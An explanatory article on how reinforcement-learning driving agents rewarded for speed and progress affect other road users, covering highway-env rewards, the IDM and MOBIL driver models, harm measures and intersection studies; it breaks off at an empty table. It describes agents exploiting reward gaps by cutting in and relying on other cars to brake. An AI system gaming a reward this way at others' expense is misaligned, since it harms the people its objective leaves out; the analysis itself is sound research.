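# Effects on other road users of reinforcement learning driving agents rewarded for progress

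## How a driving reward works and how harm to other road users is measured

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers use it to train simulated cars to keep a lane, overtake, merge and cross intersections. The designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores each moment of driving, and a learning algorithm searches for the way of driving that earns the highest total score. The formula typically rewards speed or distance and penalizes crashes, so it accounts for other road users mainly as things the agent might hit. It often ignores other effects on them, such as when a driver has to brake hard because the agent pulled in front, or when the agent follows a driver two car lengths behind for a kilometre.

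### One episode on a simulated highway

The simulator highway-env, which Edouard Leurent released in 2018, makes a convenient example because its rules are so short. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, a paper about explaining the habits of learned agents, rebuilt its standard highway for faster training and set the rules out in full. The agent drives one car (the ego vehicle) on a four-lane road with fifty other vehicles ahead. At each time step it receives an observation, which holds the position and velocity of its own car and of the four closest vehicles ahead. It then picks one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. Simple controllers turn the choice into steering and acceleration, the simulator moves everybody forward, and the agent collects its reward for that step:

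$$r_t = -1\cdot[\text{collision}] + 0.4\,\tilde v_t + 0.1\,\tilde \ell_t$$

The bracket equals 1 if the agent has just crashed and 0 otherwise. The speed term $\tilde v_t$ rises from 0 at 20 m/s (72 km/h) to 1 at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the lane term $\tilde \ell_t$ rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. An agent cruising in the rightmost lane therefore earns 0.5 a step at 30 m/s and 0.1 at 20 m/s.

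The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with less weight on the distant ones:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of its face value, and a steady reward of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10 in total. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) regard discounting in a task with a definite end as an aid to learning that does not belong in the task's definition, though nearly everyone who trains deep networks uses it.

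An episode on this highway ends when the agent crashes. In tasks with a destination, arrival also ends the episode, often with a bonus. Ending the episode matters more than the −1 penalty for a crash. Two steps of fast driving offset the penalty, but the agent also loses all the reward it would have earned after the crash, roughly 10 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

An agent can still earn more reward by accepting some crashes. In an example run by Rachum and colleagues, the agent spent its first million training steps learning to slow down and keep right, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps the score had reached 0.85. The agent then learned to speed up and crashed more often, because the extra speed earned more reward than the extra crashes lost. The algorithm was correctly maximizing its reward, and the weights in the formula determined how much extra speed made up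 for a collision.

### The general form, and what a missing term means

Most driving rewards are longer than this one, but they have the same shape. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms they found in published work into four groups and write the total as a weighted sum:

$$r = w_{\text{safety}}\, r_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{progress}}\, r_{\text{progress}} + w_{\text{comfort}}\, r_{\text{comfort}} + w_{\text{rules}}\, r_{\text{rules}}$$

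The safety term is usually a fixed penalty for a collision. Some designers make it grow with the square of the speed at impact, so that a scrape in a car park is penalised less than a motorway crash, and some add a smaller penalty for coming close to a collision. The progress term can reward current speed, distance covered, or reaching the goal, sometimes with a small penalty for every time step. The comfort term penalises harsh acceleration or abrupt changes in acceleration. Rule terms cover behaviour such as staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit.

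Most of the papers in that review add the terms without explicit weights. The terms are still weighted by their scales, as when a collision penalty of 100 is added to a speed term between 0 and 1. Where explicit weights do appear, researchers often tune them by hand. One alternative ranks the objectives strictly and considers them in order. This avoids having to set how much of one objective makes up for a loss in another, but it requires a threshold for each objective.

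Training uses only the total reward, so an outcome with no term of its own has a weight of zero and doesn't affect the total. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't change the reward and even a tiny gain in speed is enough to favour doing so.

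If an agent completes two drives at the same speeds, in the same lane and without a crash, the highway-env formula gives both the same return, even if the car behind had to brake at 6 m/s² in one of them, which is close to an emergency stop. If the drive with the braking got the agent up to 30 m/s one step sooner, it would score higher, and training would push the policy towards it.

A designer who anticipates a particular side effect can add a penalty for it, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot can disrupt its surroundings in too many ways to list. They discuss penalising the agent's overall effect on its surroundings, measured by comparing what happened with what would have happened had the agent stayed passive. Passivity is hard to define for someone carrying a heavy box across a room, and no easier to define for a car in the fast lane, where suddenly doing nothing is one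 of the more dangerous options. They also observe that side effects are a stand-in for harm to other people's interests. This idea is useful for measuring harm on a road, because the other people are mostly drivers and a simulator records everything their cars do.

Knowing that a reward ignores other road users is not enough to predict how often an agent will harm them. A collision penalty gives other drivers a little protection, even if nobody intended it to, because an agent that squeezes into a two-metre gap will sometimes get hit and lose the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. The penalty does not discourage manoeuvres that are safe for the agent but unpleasant for everyone else. Reading a reward function can show that nothing discourages a cut-in (a lane change into a gap so short that the car behind must react), but it takes an experiment to find out whether a trained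 agent cuts in, and how badly.

### Simulators and the drivers inside them

Most of the relevant experiments use one of three simulators. CARLA simulates city streets in three dimensions, with pedestrians and traffic lights, and provides camera images for the agent to drive by. Highway-env is much simpler, showing vehicles from above as rectangles on lanes, and researchers use it mostly for lane changes and merging. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) models traffic flow over whole road networks and suits questions about queues and average speeds.

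In all of them somebody has to decide how the other cars respond when the agent does something rude. A very common choice, and the one in highway-env, is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing set out in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000). It computes a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is positive when the gap is shrinking:

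$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

On an empty road, only the first part of the bracket matters. The car accelerates from standstill at $a$, and its acceleration falls to zero as its speed approaches the desired speed $v_0$. The exponent $\delta$, usually 4, determines how late the acceleration falls off. The squared term adds braking based on the ratio of the desired gap $s^*$ to the actual gap, so a car at half its desired gap gets a braking contribution of four times $a$.

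The desired gap has a fixed part $s_0$, which the driver keeps even in standing traffic, and a part $vT$, the distance the car covers in its desired time headway $T$. A third part grows with the closing speed and depends on $b$, the deceleration the driver finds comfortable. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) uses $v_0$ = 120 km/h, $T$ = 1.5 s, $s_0$ = 2 m, $a$ = 1.4 m/s² and $b$ = 2 m/s² for an ordinary car.

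The closing-speed term keeps IDM cars from crashing. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ from a distance $s$ needs a constant deceleration of $b_k = v^2/(2s)$ to stop in time. IDM brakes at roughly $b_k^2/b$, where $b$ is the comfortable deceleration. With $b$ = 2 m/s², a car that needs 1 m/s² brakes at only 0.5 m/s², so the required deceleration rises towards $b$. A car that needs 4 m/s² brakes at 8 m/s², so the required deceleration falls. The formula also has no explicit reaction time, so the car responds the instant the gap changes.

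This makes IDM traffic very good at avoiding crashes with a bad driver. A cut-in that would cause a crash with a tired human driver may only make an IDM car brake hard, so the crash count stays at zero. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the original formula does not limit braking to what tyres can deliver, and adds a limit. However, Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, list as a known flaw that IDM drivers overreact to the very small gaps that cut-ins leave. The formula guards against the car ahead stopping dead at any moment, while people mostly assume it won't.

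IDM covers only speed. For lane changes, highway-env gives its scripted cars a companion rule, MOBIL, which Treiber and Kesting also describe. A car may change lane only if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a safe limit $b_{\text{safe}}$, and only if

$$(\tilde a_c - a_c) + p\,\big[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\big] > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

Here $a$ is a car's acceleration before the lane change and $\tilde a$ its acceleration afterwards, for the car changing lanes ($c$), its new follower ($n$) and its old follower ($o$). The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ stops cars from changing lanes for a trivial gain. The politeness factor $p$ is the weight given to the followers' gains and losses relative to the driver's own, and most other lane-changing models in effect set it to zero. So the scripted traffic obeys a limit on the braking it forces on others, while the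 learning agent has no such limit unless its reward or controls impose one.

### Measuring harm when nobody crashes

The simplest measures use only the gap between two cars and their speeds. Time headway is the gap divided by the speed of the car behind, and tailgating means driving at too short a headway. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the time until the cars touch if neither changes speed.

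Kesting and colleagues simulated a car that merges 10 m ahead of another while both travel at 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s. The headway is 10/22.2 = 0.45 s, less than a third of what the driver behind wants. The closing speed is zero, so the TTC is infinite. They also simulated a harsher cut-in, in which the car behind approaches at 110 km/h. The table compares both with an invented case in which a fast car approaches a slow one from a distance.

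| Situation | Gap | Speed behind / ahead | Headway | TTC | Steady braking needed if the car ahead holds its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in at equal speed | 10 m | 80 / 80 km/h | 0.45 s | infinite | none |
| Cut-in by a slower car | 10 m | 110 / 80 km/h | 0.33 s | 1.2 s | 3.5 m/s² |
| Fast approach from a distance | 60 m | 108 / 36 km/h | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 3.3 m/s² |

Headway misses the danger in the bottom row. Two seconds is a perfectly respectable gap, and the driver still has to brake firmly within a moment or two. (Traffic engineers also often measure headway from front bumper to front bumper, which adds a car's length and turns the 0.45 s into something nearer 0.7 s, so thresholds from different studies may not be comparable.)

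TTC does not detect tailgating when both cars travel at the same speed. An agent that follows 10 m behind another car for an hour, with both at 80 km/h, has an infinite TTC throughout. Yet if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the agent takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard, they collide 1.75 s after the first car starts braking, at a speed difference of 29 km/h. Abouelazm and colleagues report that TTC is preferred over headway in reward design because a small TTC almost always calls for immediate action, while a small headway may not. That is a fair argument for using TTC to detect emergencies, but a study that reports only TTC cannot show whether an agent follows too closely at a matched speed.

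Imposed braking is a more direct measure of harm. It is the deceleration that the agent's manoeuvre made necessary for another driver, and measuring it properly means subtracting what that driver would have done anyway, as MOBIL does with $\tilde a_n - a_n$. The weakness is that in a simulator the result depends on the model driving the other car. For the equal-speed cut-in, the desired gap $s^*$ is 2 + 22.2 × 1.5 = 35.3 m, three and a half times the actual gap, and the IDM formula gives a braking deceleration of about 16 m/s². Kesting and colleagues capped braking at 8 m/s², the most they assumed to be physically possible, and the IDM car reached the cap. In the same cut-in, a car driven by their modified model, which they designed for real adaptive cruise control, never braked harder than 2 m/s².

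The same manoeuvre by the agent can therefore count as causing an emergency stop or a gentle slowdown, depending on the driver model. The loss of speed barely differed, with the IDM car dropping to about 68 km/h and the other to about 69. Since speed loss depended much less on the driver model, at least in this case, it seems worth reporting alongside peak braking.

A measure that covers only the car directly behind will also miss effects further back. In dense traffic, one needless touch of the brakes can grow, from car to car, into a jam. Treiber and Kesting built a simulator in which the user can trigger such a jam by making a single car brake, and they note that it doesn't affect that car. The driver probably doesn't even notice, because the jam takes several minutes to develop.

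Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, in m/s³, and is used to approximate the lurch a passenger feels. It detects rough driving that peak braking can miss, such as repeated sharp presses of the pedal. It is a poor measure of danger, because a car can have low jerk until the moment it hits the lorry in front.

The last measure is the number of near misses, or conflicts, which are encounters without contact that pass some threshold, such as a TTC below a certain number of seconds or braking above a certain rate. These counts are easy to report but hard to compare. The equal-speed cut-in in front of an IDM car, for example, is not a near miss under any TTC threshold but is one under almost any braking threshold. A count per kilometre is more reliable than a count per episode, because a crash ends the episode and an agent that crashes early has less time to cause near misses.

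Another approach is to examine the agent's policy instead of the outcome. Rachum and colleagues suggest measuring tailgating as the average probability that the agent does not choose to slow down, over a fixed set of observations in which it is close behind another car. This needs no new simulation and does not depend on how the other driver is modelled. However, the result depends on which observations are chosen, and it does not show whether anyone on the road was worse off.

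### Whose comfort

"Comfort" in a driving reward nearly always means the comfort of the person inside the agent's car. The industry standard that Abouelazm and colleagues cite defines it by the vibrations that reach the passenger's spine. In the papers they reviewed, comfort terms mostly penalise the agent's own acceleration or jerk. Only one paper counts headway towards comfort, and nine leave comfort out. Knox and colleagues give a better list of what a driving reward ought to measure, because it includes passenger experience and, as a separate item, the effects on people in other cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

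A jerk penalty on the agent indirectly helps other road users, because a car that brakes gently gives the driver behind more time and a car that does not lurch is easier to predict. But the penalty does little in the equal-speed cut-in. The merging car holds a steady 80 km/h and can cross the lane line smoothly, so its jerk term stays close to zero. The car behind does all of the braking, which the reward does not measure. The penalty could even make matters worse in some situations. When two cars are heading for the same gap, one of them has to slow down, and an agent penalized only for its own braking has an incentive to leave the braking to the other car.

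## Crossing an intersection quickly and making other cars brake

Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of how much a learned driving agent makes other cars brake. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents to get through intersections without traffic lights and recorded crashes, crossing times and how long other cars spent braking. They proposed braking time as a measure of how much the agent disrupts traffic.

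### The reward, the road and the rule

The agent earns +1 for reaching its goal, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 at every time step. A step lasts 0.2 s, so the agent loses 0.05 for each second it waits, and the penalty for a collision equals that for 200 seconds of waiting. A trial lasts at most 20 s, by which time the step penalties add up to 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. The agent receives no penalty when other cars brake.

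The trials ran in SUMO. The agent's car started from a standstill, and the traffic followed the IDM with some random driver imperfection, at up to 45 mph (20 m/s). The five scenarios were a right turn, a left turn, a left turn across two lanes, a straight crossing, and a "challenge" crossing of six lanes with much denser traffic.

The paper compares two ways of giving the agent control. In both, the car follows a fixed path and the agent decides only when and how fast to move. The Time-to-Go agent chooses between waiting and going, and can't stop once it goes. The Sequential agent can accelerate, brake or hold its speed all the way across, so it could slow down halfway and let a car pass. Both use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each available action. The Sequential agent learned more slowly, so it was given each car's time to collision as an extra input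 and a million practice trials per scenario, compared with 250,000 for Time-to-Go.

The baseline was a hand-written rule of the same type that the authors used on their own autonomous car. It assumes that every approaching car will keep its present speed, and the car it controls sets off only when the time to collision (TTC) exceeds a threshold. For each scenario, the authors chose the lowest threshold that produced no collisions, then ran 10,000 trials of each method.

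### What happened to the other cars

Each cell lists the rule, the Sequential agent and the Time-to-Go agent, in that order.

| Scenario | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Crossing time (s) | Others' braking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 99.61 / 99.5 / 99.96 | 0 / 0.47 / 0.04 | 6.46 / 5.47 / 4.63 | 0.31 / 0.88 / 0.45 |
| Left turn | 99.7 / 99.99 / 99.99 | 0 / 0 / 0.01 | 6.97 / 5.26 / 5.24 | 0.52 / 0.38 / 0.46 |
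| Left, two lanes | 99.42 / 99.79 / 99.99 | 0 / 0.11 / 0.01 | 7.59 / 7.13 / 5.40 | 0.21 / 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Straight | 99.91 / 99.76 / 99.78 | 0 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 6.19 / 4.40 / 4.63 | 0.57 / 0.61 / 0.48 |
| Six lanes | 39.2 / 82.97 / 98.46 | 0 / 1.37 / 0.84 | 12.55 / 9.94 / 7.94 | 1.65 / 1.94 / 1.98 |

In successful trials, the Time-to-Go agent crossed 28% faster on average than the rule, and the Sequential agent 19% faster. Isele and colleagues judged the braking times comparable and reported no conclusive evidence that the agents were more aggressive than the rule.

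At the four smaller intersections, the Time-to-Go agent crossed about a quarter faster than the other method, yet the table shows that other cars braked for an average of 0.40 s per trial with both. This was the case even though the agent's reward gave it no direct reason to avoid making other cars brake.

The right-turn result is harder to dismiss. Other cars braked nearly three times as long for the Sequential agent as for the rule, and almost 50% longer for Time-to-Go than for the rule. Chance variation between trials can hardly explain the larger gap. With 10,000 trials per method, braking time would need a standard deviation of around 20 s, the full length of a trial, for a difference of 0.57 s to be unremarkable. A second training run might still have produced an agent that caused less braking, since the table has only one number for each scheme. Pulling into traffic from a standstill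 does not by itself explain the result, because left turns also involve it, and there the Sequential agent caused the least braking of the three methods.

The six-lane results are weak evidence of which driver makes other cars brake more. The rule never crashed there but ran out of time in 60.8% of trials, and a car waiting at the line makes nobody brake. If the averages cover all trials, the rule's 1.65 s works out at 4.2 s of braking per completed crossing, against 2.0 s for Time-to-Go, so the agent appears to disturb traffic far less. But cars in six busy lanes probably brake often anyway, and more of that braking is counted against a car that waits 20 s than against one that leaves after 8 s. The paper doesn't say whether failed trials count towards the average, or how much the traffic brakes when the agent isn't there.

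This background braking also affects the other rows, because the rule's trials last longer. As a share of crossing time, braking time is higher for Time-to-Go than for the rule at all four smaller intersections. It is twice as high in the right turn, and the gap is much smaller elsewhere. Whether this comparison is fairer depends on how much of the braking was unrelated to the agent.

Background braking probably made up much of the total. The paper describes the rule as waiting until every car has cleared its path, yet at the straight crossing other cars braked for longer in the rule's trials than in Time-to-Go's.

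Braking time also doesn't reflect how hard drivers brake. Slowing from 20 m/s to 15 m/s takes 5 s at 1 m/s² but only about 0.6 s at 8 m/s². An agent that pulls out close in front of a car can therefore rank above one that leaves the driver time to slow gently. The average hides the worst encounters too, since 0.45 s per trial could mean 0.45 s of braking in every trial, or 4.5 s in one trial out of ten and none in the rest.

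One learned policy aimed to pass very close behind a car that had just gone by. The driver of that car has no reason to brake, even if the close pass is alarming. The maneuver saved time but differed from how the authors drive. They thought it was useful in dense traffic but warned that too much of it could disrupt other drivers.

They also report that the agents could anticipate whether oncoming cars would have time to brake. This helps an agent wait for a car that can't stop in time, but it is just as useful for pulling out in front of one that can.

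Tuning the rule to zero collisions in traffic that brakes further complicates the comparison. The lowest collision-free threshold may depend on other drivers braking, so the rule can't serve as a standard of courtesy. The rule is also slow. Changing its threshold trades crossing time against collisions, and the learned agent beat it at every setting tested. Plotting braking time across the same thresholds would show how much the rule disrupts traffic when it is as fast as the agent, but the table gives braking time at only one threshold per scenario.

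### Traffic that cannot brake

In a second set of experiments, the other cars could not slow down, so that overlooking a hidden car would more often end in a crash. Braking time was therefore not measured. The task was a left turn across two lanes, with objects 30, 60 or 90 m long blocking the view. These experiments also included a Creep-and-Go agent, which can edge forward before committing to the turn. The table gives collision rates, with success rates in brackets.

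| Length of object | Rule with creeping | Time-to-Go | Creep-and-Go | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0% (84.1%) | 29.2% (70.7%) | 7.1% (92.8%) | 7.3% (92.6%) |
| 60 m | 0% (83.1%) | 36.65% (57.2%) | 7.1% (92.9%) | 11.05% (88.9%) |
| 90 m | 0% (87.6%) | 27.9% (26.3%) | 3.7% (96.3%) | 13.8% (86.2%) |

In the earlier two-lane left turn, Time-to-Go crashed in 0.01% of trials and the Sequential agent in 0.11%. The jump from those rates may mean that other drivers' braking had been preventing many crashes, but the later experiment also had a blocked view, twice the traffic density, a different network and a time limit three times as long, at 60 s.

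The blocked view clearly caused many of the crashes. Time-to-Go can't edge forward to see around an obstacle, and it crashed between four and eight times as often as Creep-and-Go in the same traffic. The rule with creeping never crashed, so it was possible to cross safely without help from other road users. But it needed almost 29 s on average and failed to cross in 12 to 17% of trials. The learned agents that could creep were much faster but sometimes crashed, a tradeoff that a reward like this one can favor.

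A cleaner test would take an agent trained among braking cars, keep its view and the traffic unchanged, and switch off only the other cars' braking. *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation* (2021) describes training in SUMO with cars that ignore the agent, so that it can't learn to exploit their braking. This is a sensible precaution, but it means nobody can measure in those runs how much the agent makes other cars brake. The same limit applies to *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026), where four other cars cross the intersection at constant speed whatever the agent does.

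Recordings of real traffic have a similar problem because the recorded cars can't brake in response to the agent. In *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*, Isele and Cosgun (2017) trained a network on about a minute of sensor data from a junction in Mountain View, California. They point out that such data can't show how the agent affects other drivers.

### Putting the braking into the reward

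Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), two of whom co-wrote the original paper, write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* that the earlier policy, which optimized efficiency, might disrupt traffic in practice. This is much less reassuring than "no conclusive evidence", though both can be true.

The new agent earned +1 for a crossing and lost 0.1 for every time step in which another car was braking, so two seconds of braking cancelled the reward. To avoid crashes, a separate module predicted where each car would go and blocked any action that might lead to an overlap. For comparison, a second agent was trained to keep as far as possible from the nearest car. Over 1,000 trials each, the agent with the braking penalty caused the least braking, though the text does not quantify the reduction.

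The two agents also behaved differently. A car entering a gap between two others keeps the most distance from both by aiming for the middle, but the driver behind has to brake less if it enters right behind the first car. Accordingly, the researchers found that the agent with the braking penalty might come up very close behind a car. The penalty also counted steps of braking regardless of force, so the agent lost less reward for causing a short emergency stop than for causing a long, gentle slowdown.

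Other intersection studies changed the reward or the agent's information but didn't report whether other cars had to brake. *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues, 2020) used CARLA to compare an agent penalized only for collisions and lost time with one penalized for risk. The second agent received the full risk penalty unless it could still stop before the other car's path or clear that path before the car arrived. It received no penalty if it had room to stop at the line or more than three seconds to spare. The first agent tended to drive fast towards a blocked view and then stop suddenly, while the second slowed down earlier. A three-second margin should reduce braking by crossing traffic, and fewer sudden stops should help following drivers, but these are inferences from the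 reward and the agent's own actions.

The clearest case is a simulated T-intersection in *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2021), where some drivers yield when the agent moves in front of them and others carry on and hit it. The agent receives an estimate of each driver's style based on how the car has been moving. In the illustrated episode, it waits for a driver who will yield and then cuts in front, once in each lane. The paper counts successes, collisions and timeouts, so a driver giving way is recorded only as a success for the agent. Any braking was probably mild, because the yielding drivers wanted to go only 2.4 m/s, about the pace of a jog. On a faster road, the same strategy would put the burden of braking on the drivers most willing to yield.

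A driving agent can also give too much weight to other drivers. In *Towards Socially Responsive Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) added the safety and efficiency of nearby cars to the reward and varied the weight these received. With no weight on others, the agent in one illustrated case pushed through between two cars. With a small weight, it went ahead of a cautious driver and gave way to an aggressive one. The paper compares average rewards across the weights, but this gives little evidence of who was better off because the reward formula itself changes with the weight. At the highest weights, the agent learned that standing still earned it the most reward, and in the paper's example it stayed stopped at the intersection while traffic backed up in its lane.

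## Changing lanes on a simulated highway, where cutting in costs the agent nothing

Isele and colleagues measured how long other cars spent braking at intersections. Highway studies rarely measure even that, although a lane change in traffic usually puts the agent directly in front of another car. The highway-env reward is a simple example of the problem because it has only the three terms introduced earlier: −1 for a crash, up to 0.4 per step for speed, and up to 0.1 for keeping right.

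### What a faster lane is worth

Suppose ten steps remain and a slow car is holding the agent at 25 m/s, halfway up the speed range. Leave out discounting and the lane term. If the agent stays where it is, it earns 0.2 a step, or 2.0 in total. If it moves into the next lane and drives at 30 m/s, it earns 4.0. If it crashes at once, it gets −1 and the episode ends. With a crash probability of $p$, changing lanes has the higher expected return when

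$$4(1-p) - p > 2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 0.4$$

So the reward favors the lane change up to a 40% risk of crashing. With forty steps left, the limit is 47%. The lane term pulls the other way if the agent has to leave the rightmost lane, and brings the ten-step limit down to 29%. (Strictly, the formula still pays for speed on the step of the crash, so all of these limits are slightly too low.)

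Rachum and colleagues give this formula and use a rescaled version only to report results. The simulator itself, highway-env, rescales rewards by default, according to *Highway*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which hosts the simulator. It adds 1 to each step's reward and divides by 1.5, so the result lies between 0 and 1. With rescaling, staying put for ten steps earns 8.0, fast driving earns 9.33 and an immediate crash earns 0. The break-even risk falls from 40% to one in seven, or about 14%, and this lower figure is the same however many steps remain.

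The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* defends the rescaling on the ground that shifting and scaling rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true when every episode has the same length, but here a crash ends the episode early, so adding a positive constant to every step rewards the agent for staying alive. The same note relies on this effect to justify forbidding negative rewards, since an agent that expects to lose reward at every step may prefer to crash early.

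A study that reports using "the highway-env reward" could therefore mean either of two rewards that treat risk rather differently. In both, the risk that counts is that the agent itself will crash.

### The car that gets cut off

Now take the car in the next lane. It is traveling at its desired speed of 28 m/s when the agent, at 25 m/s, moves in 20 m ahead of it. Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* has the numbers that the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) needs. The comfortable acceleration is 3 m/s², the comfortable deceleration 5 m/s² and the desired headway 1.5 s. The fixed part of the desired gap is 10 m, which includes a 5 m car length, so the 20 m between bumpers counts as 25 m. The closing speed is 3 m/s, which gives

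$$s^* = 10 + 1.5\times 28 + \frac{28\times 3}{2\sqrt{3\times 5}} \approx 62.8\ \text{m}, \qquad 3\times\left(\frac{62.8}{25}\right)^2 \approx 19\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The simulator caps braking at 6 m/s², so the car behind brakes at that limit. If the agent holds 25 m/s, the car behind slows from 28 to about 20 m/s within two and a half seconds, by a rough calculation from the same formula.

The table adds three more cases. In two of them, the agent has just passed a slower car and moves back in front of it. These are probably the more common kind, since the surrounding cars were 20 to 30% slower than the agent in the fastest traffic situations that Rachum and colleagues printed.

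| Agent / car behind | Gap | Braking by the formula | Braking applied | Braking needed if the agent holds its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 28 m/s | 20 m | 19.0 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |
| 25 / 28 m/s | 60 m | 2.8 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² | under 0.1 m/s² |
| 30 / 23 m/s | 10 m | 7.5 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | none |
| 30 / 23 m/s | 20 m | 2.7 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² | none |

The last column shows how much IDM overreacts in these cases. In the bottom two rows, the car brakes for a vehicle that is pulling away from it. A human driver might only lift off the accelerator in the situation in the top row.

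The reward does not include any of this braking, and in the bottom two rows it slightly favours cutting in early. Each lane further right adds about 0.03 per step, so an agent that moves back a second sooner earns that much more.

In the version by Rachum and colleagues, the agent observes only vehicles that are ahead or almost alongside, so it could hardly learn to take the car behind into account. Even if the reward included a penalty for that car's braking, the agent could anticipate the penalty only by learning that lane changes are risky on average.

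The collision term in the Farama Foundation's reward code also depends only on whether the agent's own car has crashed. If the agent cuts off a car that then brakes and is hit by a third, the agent loses no reward and the episode continues. One variant of the environment, which many people would choose for training because it runs about fifteen times as fast, doesn't check for collisions among the other cars.

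### How yielding traffic hides crashes

The crash risk used in calculating the 40% limit, which makes the reward look reckless, depends on the other driver as well as on the lane change. In a harsher cut-in, the agent is travelling at 20 m/s and a car 12 m behind it is travelling at 30 m/s. An IDM car brakes at 6 m/s² the instant the agent appears. The gap shrinks by 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 m before the car matches the agent's speed, which leaves 3.7 m between them.

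A driver with the same brakes but a one-second reaction time would close 10 m of the gap before braking and hit the agent at a speed difference of about 31 km/h. At the same initial closing speed, any gap between 8.3 m and 18.3 m would lead to a crash with this driver, while the simulated driver would brake in time and the braking would go unrecorded.

During training, the agent moves into the 12 m gap with an IDM car behind, receives no penalty, and raises its estimate of the value of such gaps. With the slower driver behind, it would lose 1 point and all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

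Using highway-env's AggressiveVehicle driver class doesn't fix this, because in a close cut-in it brakes as hard as the ordinary driver. It uses a simpler formula, braking at 0.5 m/s² for every meter by which the distance falls short of a desired value, which is 72.5 m at 25 m/s. When another car at the same speed moves in 20 m ahead, the formula gives almost 24 m/s², and the simulator again applies its maximum of 6 m/s². A useful test would need a delay before braking, weaker brakes, or some drivers who aren't looking.

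### The stricter rule for scripted cars

The scripted cars also change lanes, following a rule called MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by a Lane change"). The rule's politeness factor sets the weight given to the followers' gains and losses, and in the highway-env code it is 0.0 by default. With that setting, only the scripted car's own gain counts toward whether a lane change is worth making.

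The politeness of zero in highway-env was chosen by the people who wrote the simulator and is not a property of MOBIL. AutomotiveSimulator, a separate program from Stanford's SISL laboratory, sets the default to 0.35. Suppose a car would gain 0.3 m/s² by changing lanes, but its new follower, which had been driving at a steady speed, would have to brake at 1.9 m/s². With a politeness of zero, the gain exceeds the highway-env threshold of 0.2 m/s², and the car changes lanes. With 0.35, the result is 0.3 − 0.35 × 1.9, or about −0.37 m/s², and the car stays in its lane.

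MOBIL's limit on the new follower's braking applies even at zero politeness. Farama Foundation's *Behavior* labels this condition "do not cut-in", and the default limit is 2 m/s². For the lane change in the top row of the table, a scripted car would wait for a gap of 72 m, whereas the learning agent moved into a gap of 20 m. For the return to the slower lane, a scripted car would wait until it was 24 m ahead of the new follower.

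These gaps are very cautious because IDM brakes so readily, and if every car required 72 m, there would be few lane changes. Even so, when an agent in highway-env overtakes more and travels faster than the cars around it, part of its advantage may come from gaps that the rules forbid the others to use.

### What trained agents did

The maintainers of highway-env deliberately left following distance out of the reward. They explain in *Rewards* that they prefer a simple formula and want sensible driving to emerge from it. They argue that an agent should learn to keep its distance because the car ahead could brake at any time and the agent would then hit it. This argument is reasonable for the car ahead, but it doesn't protect the car behind, which brakes to avoid the agent, so the agent is rarely penalized for a crash.

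Few studies report headway, time to collision (TTC) or near misses for highway agents trained only on speed and collisions. Rachum and colleagues define a measure of tailgating but don't apply it. They instead picked six situations by hand in which an action had led to a crash two steps later, and tracked how readily the agent chose that action as training progressed.

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LA-RL*, come closest. They built a highway driver in which a small language model chooses the lane and a separate planner handles steering and braking. For comparison, they ran several standard agents, some using a deep Q-network (DQN) and others using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small steps. The tests used a three-lane highway-env road, with 100 trials of 60 s at each of three traffic densities. The table gives the results in light traffic. A higher TTC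 score is safer, though the paper doesn't explain how the score is calculated.

| Agent | Trials completed | Mean speed | TTC score | Lane changes per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
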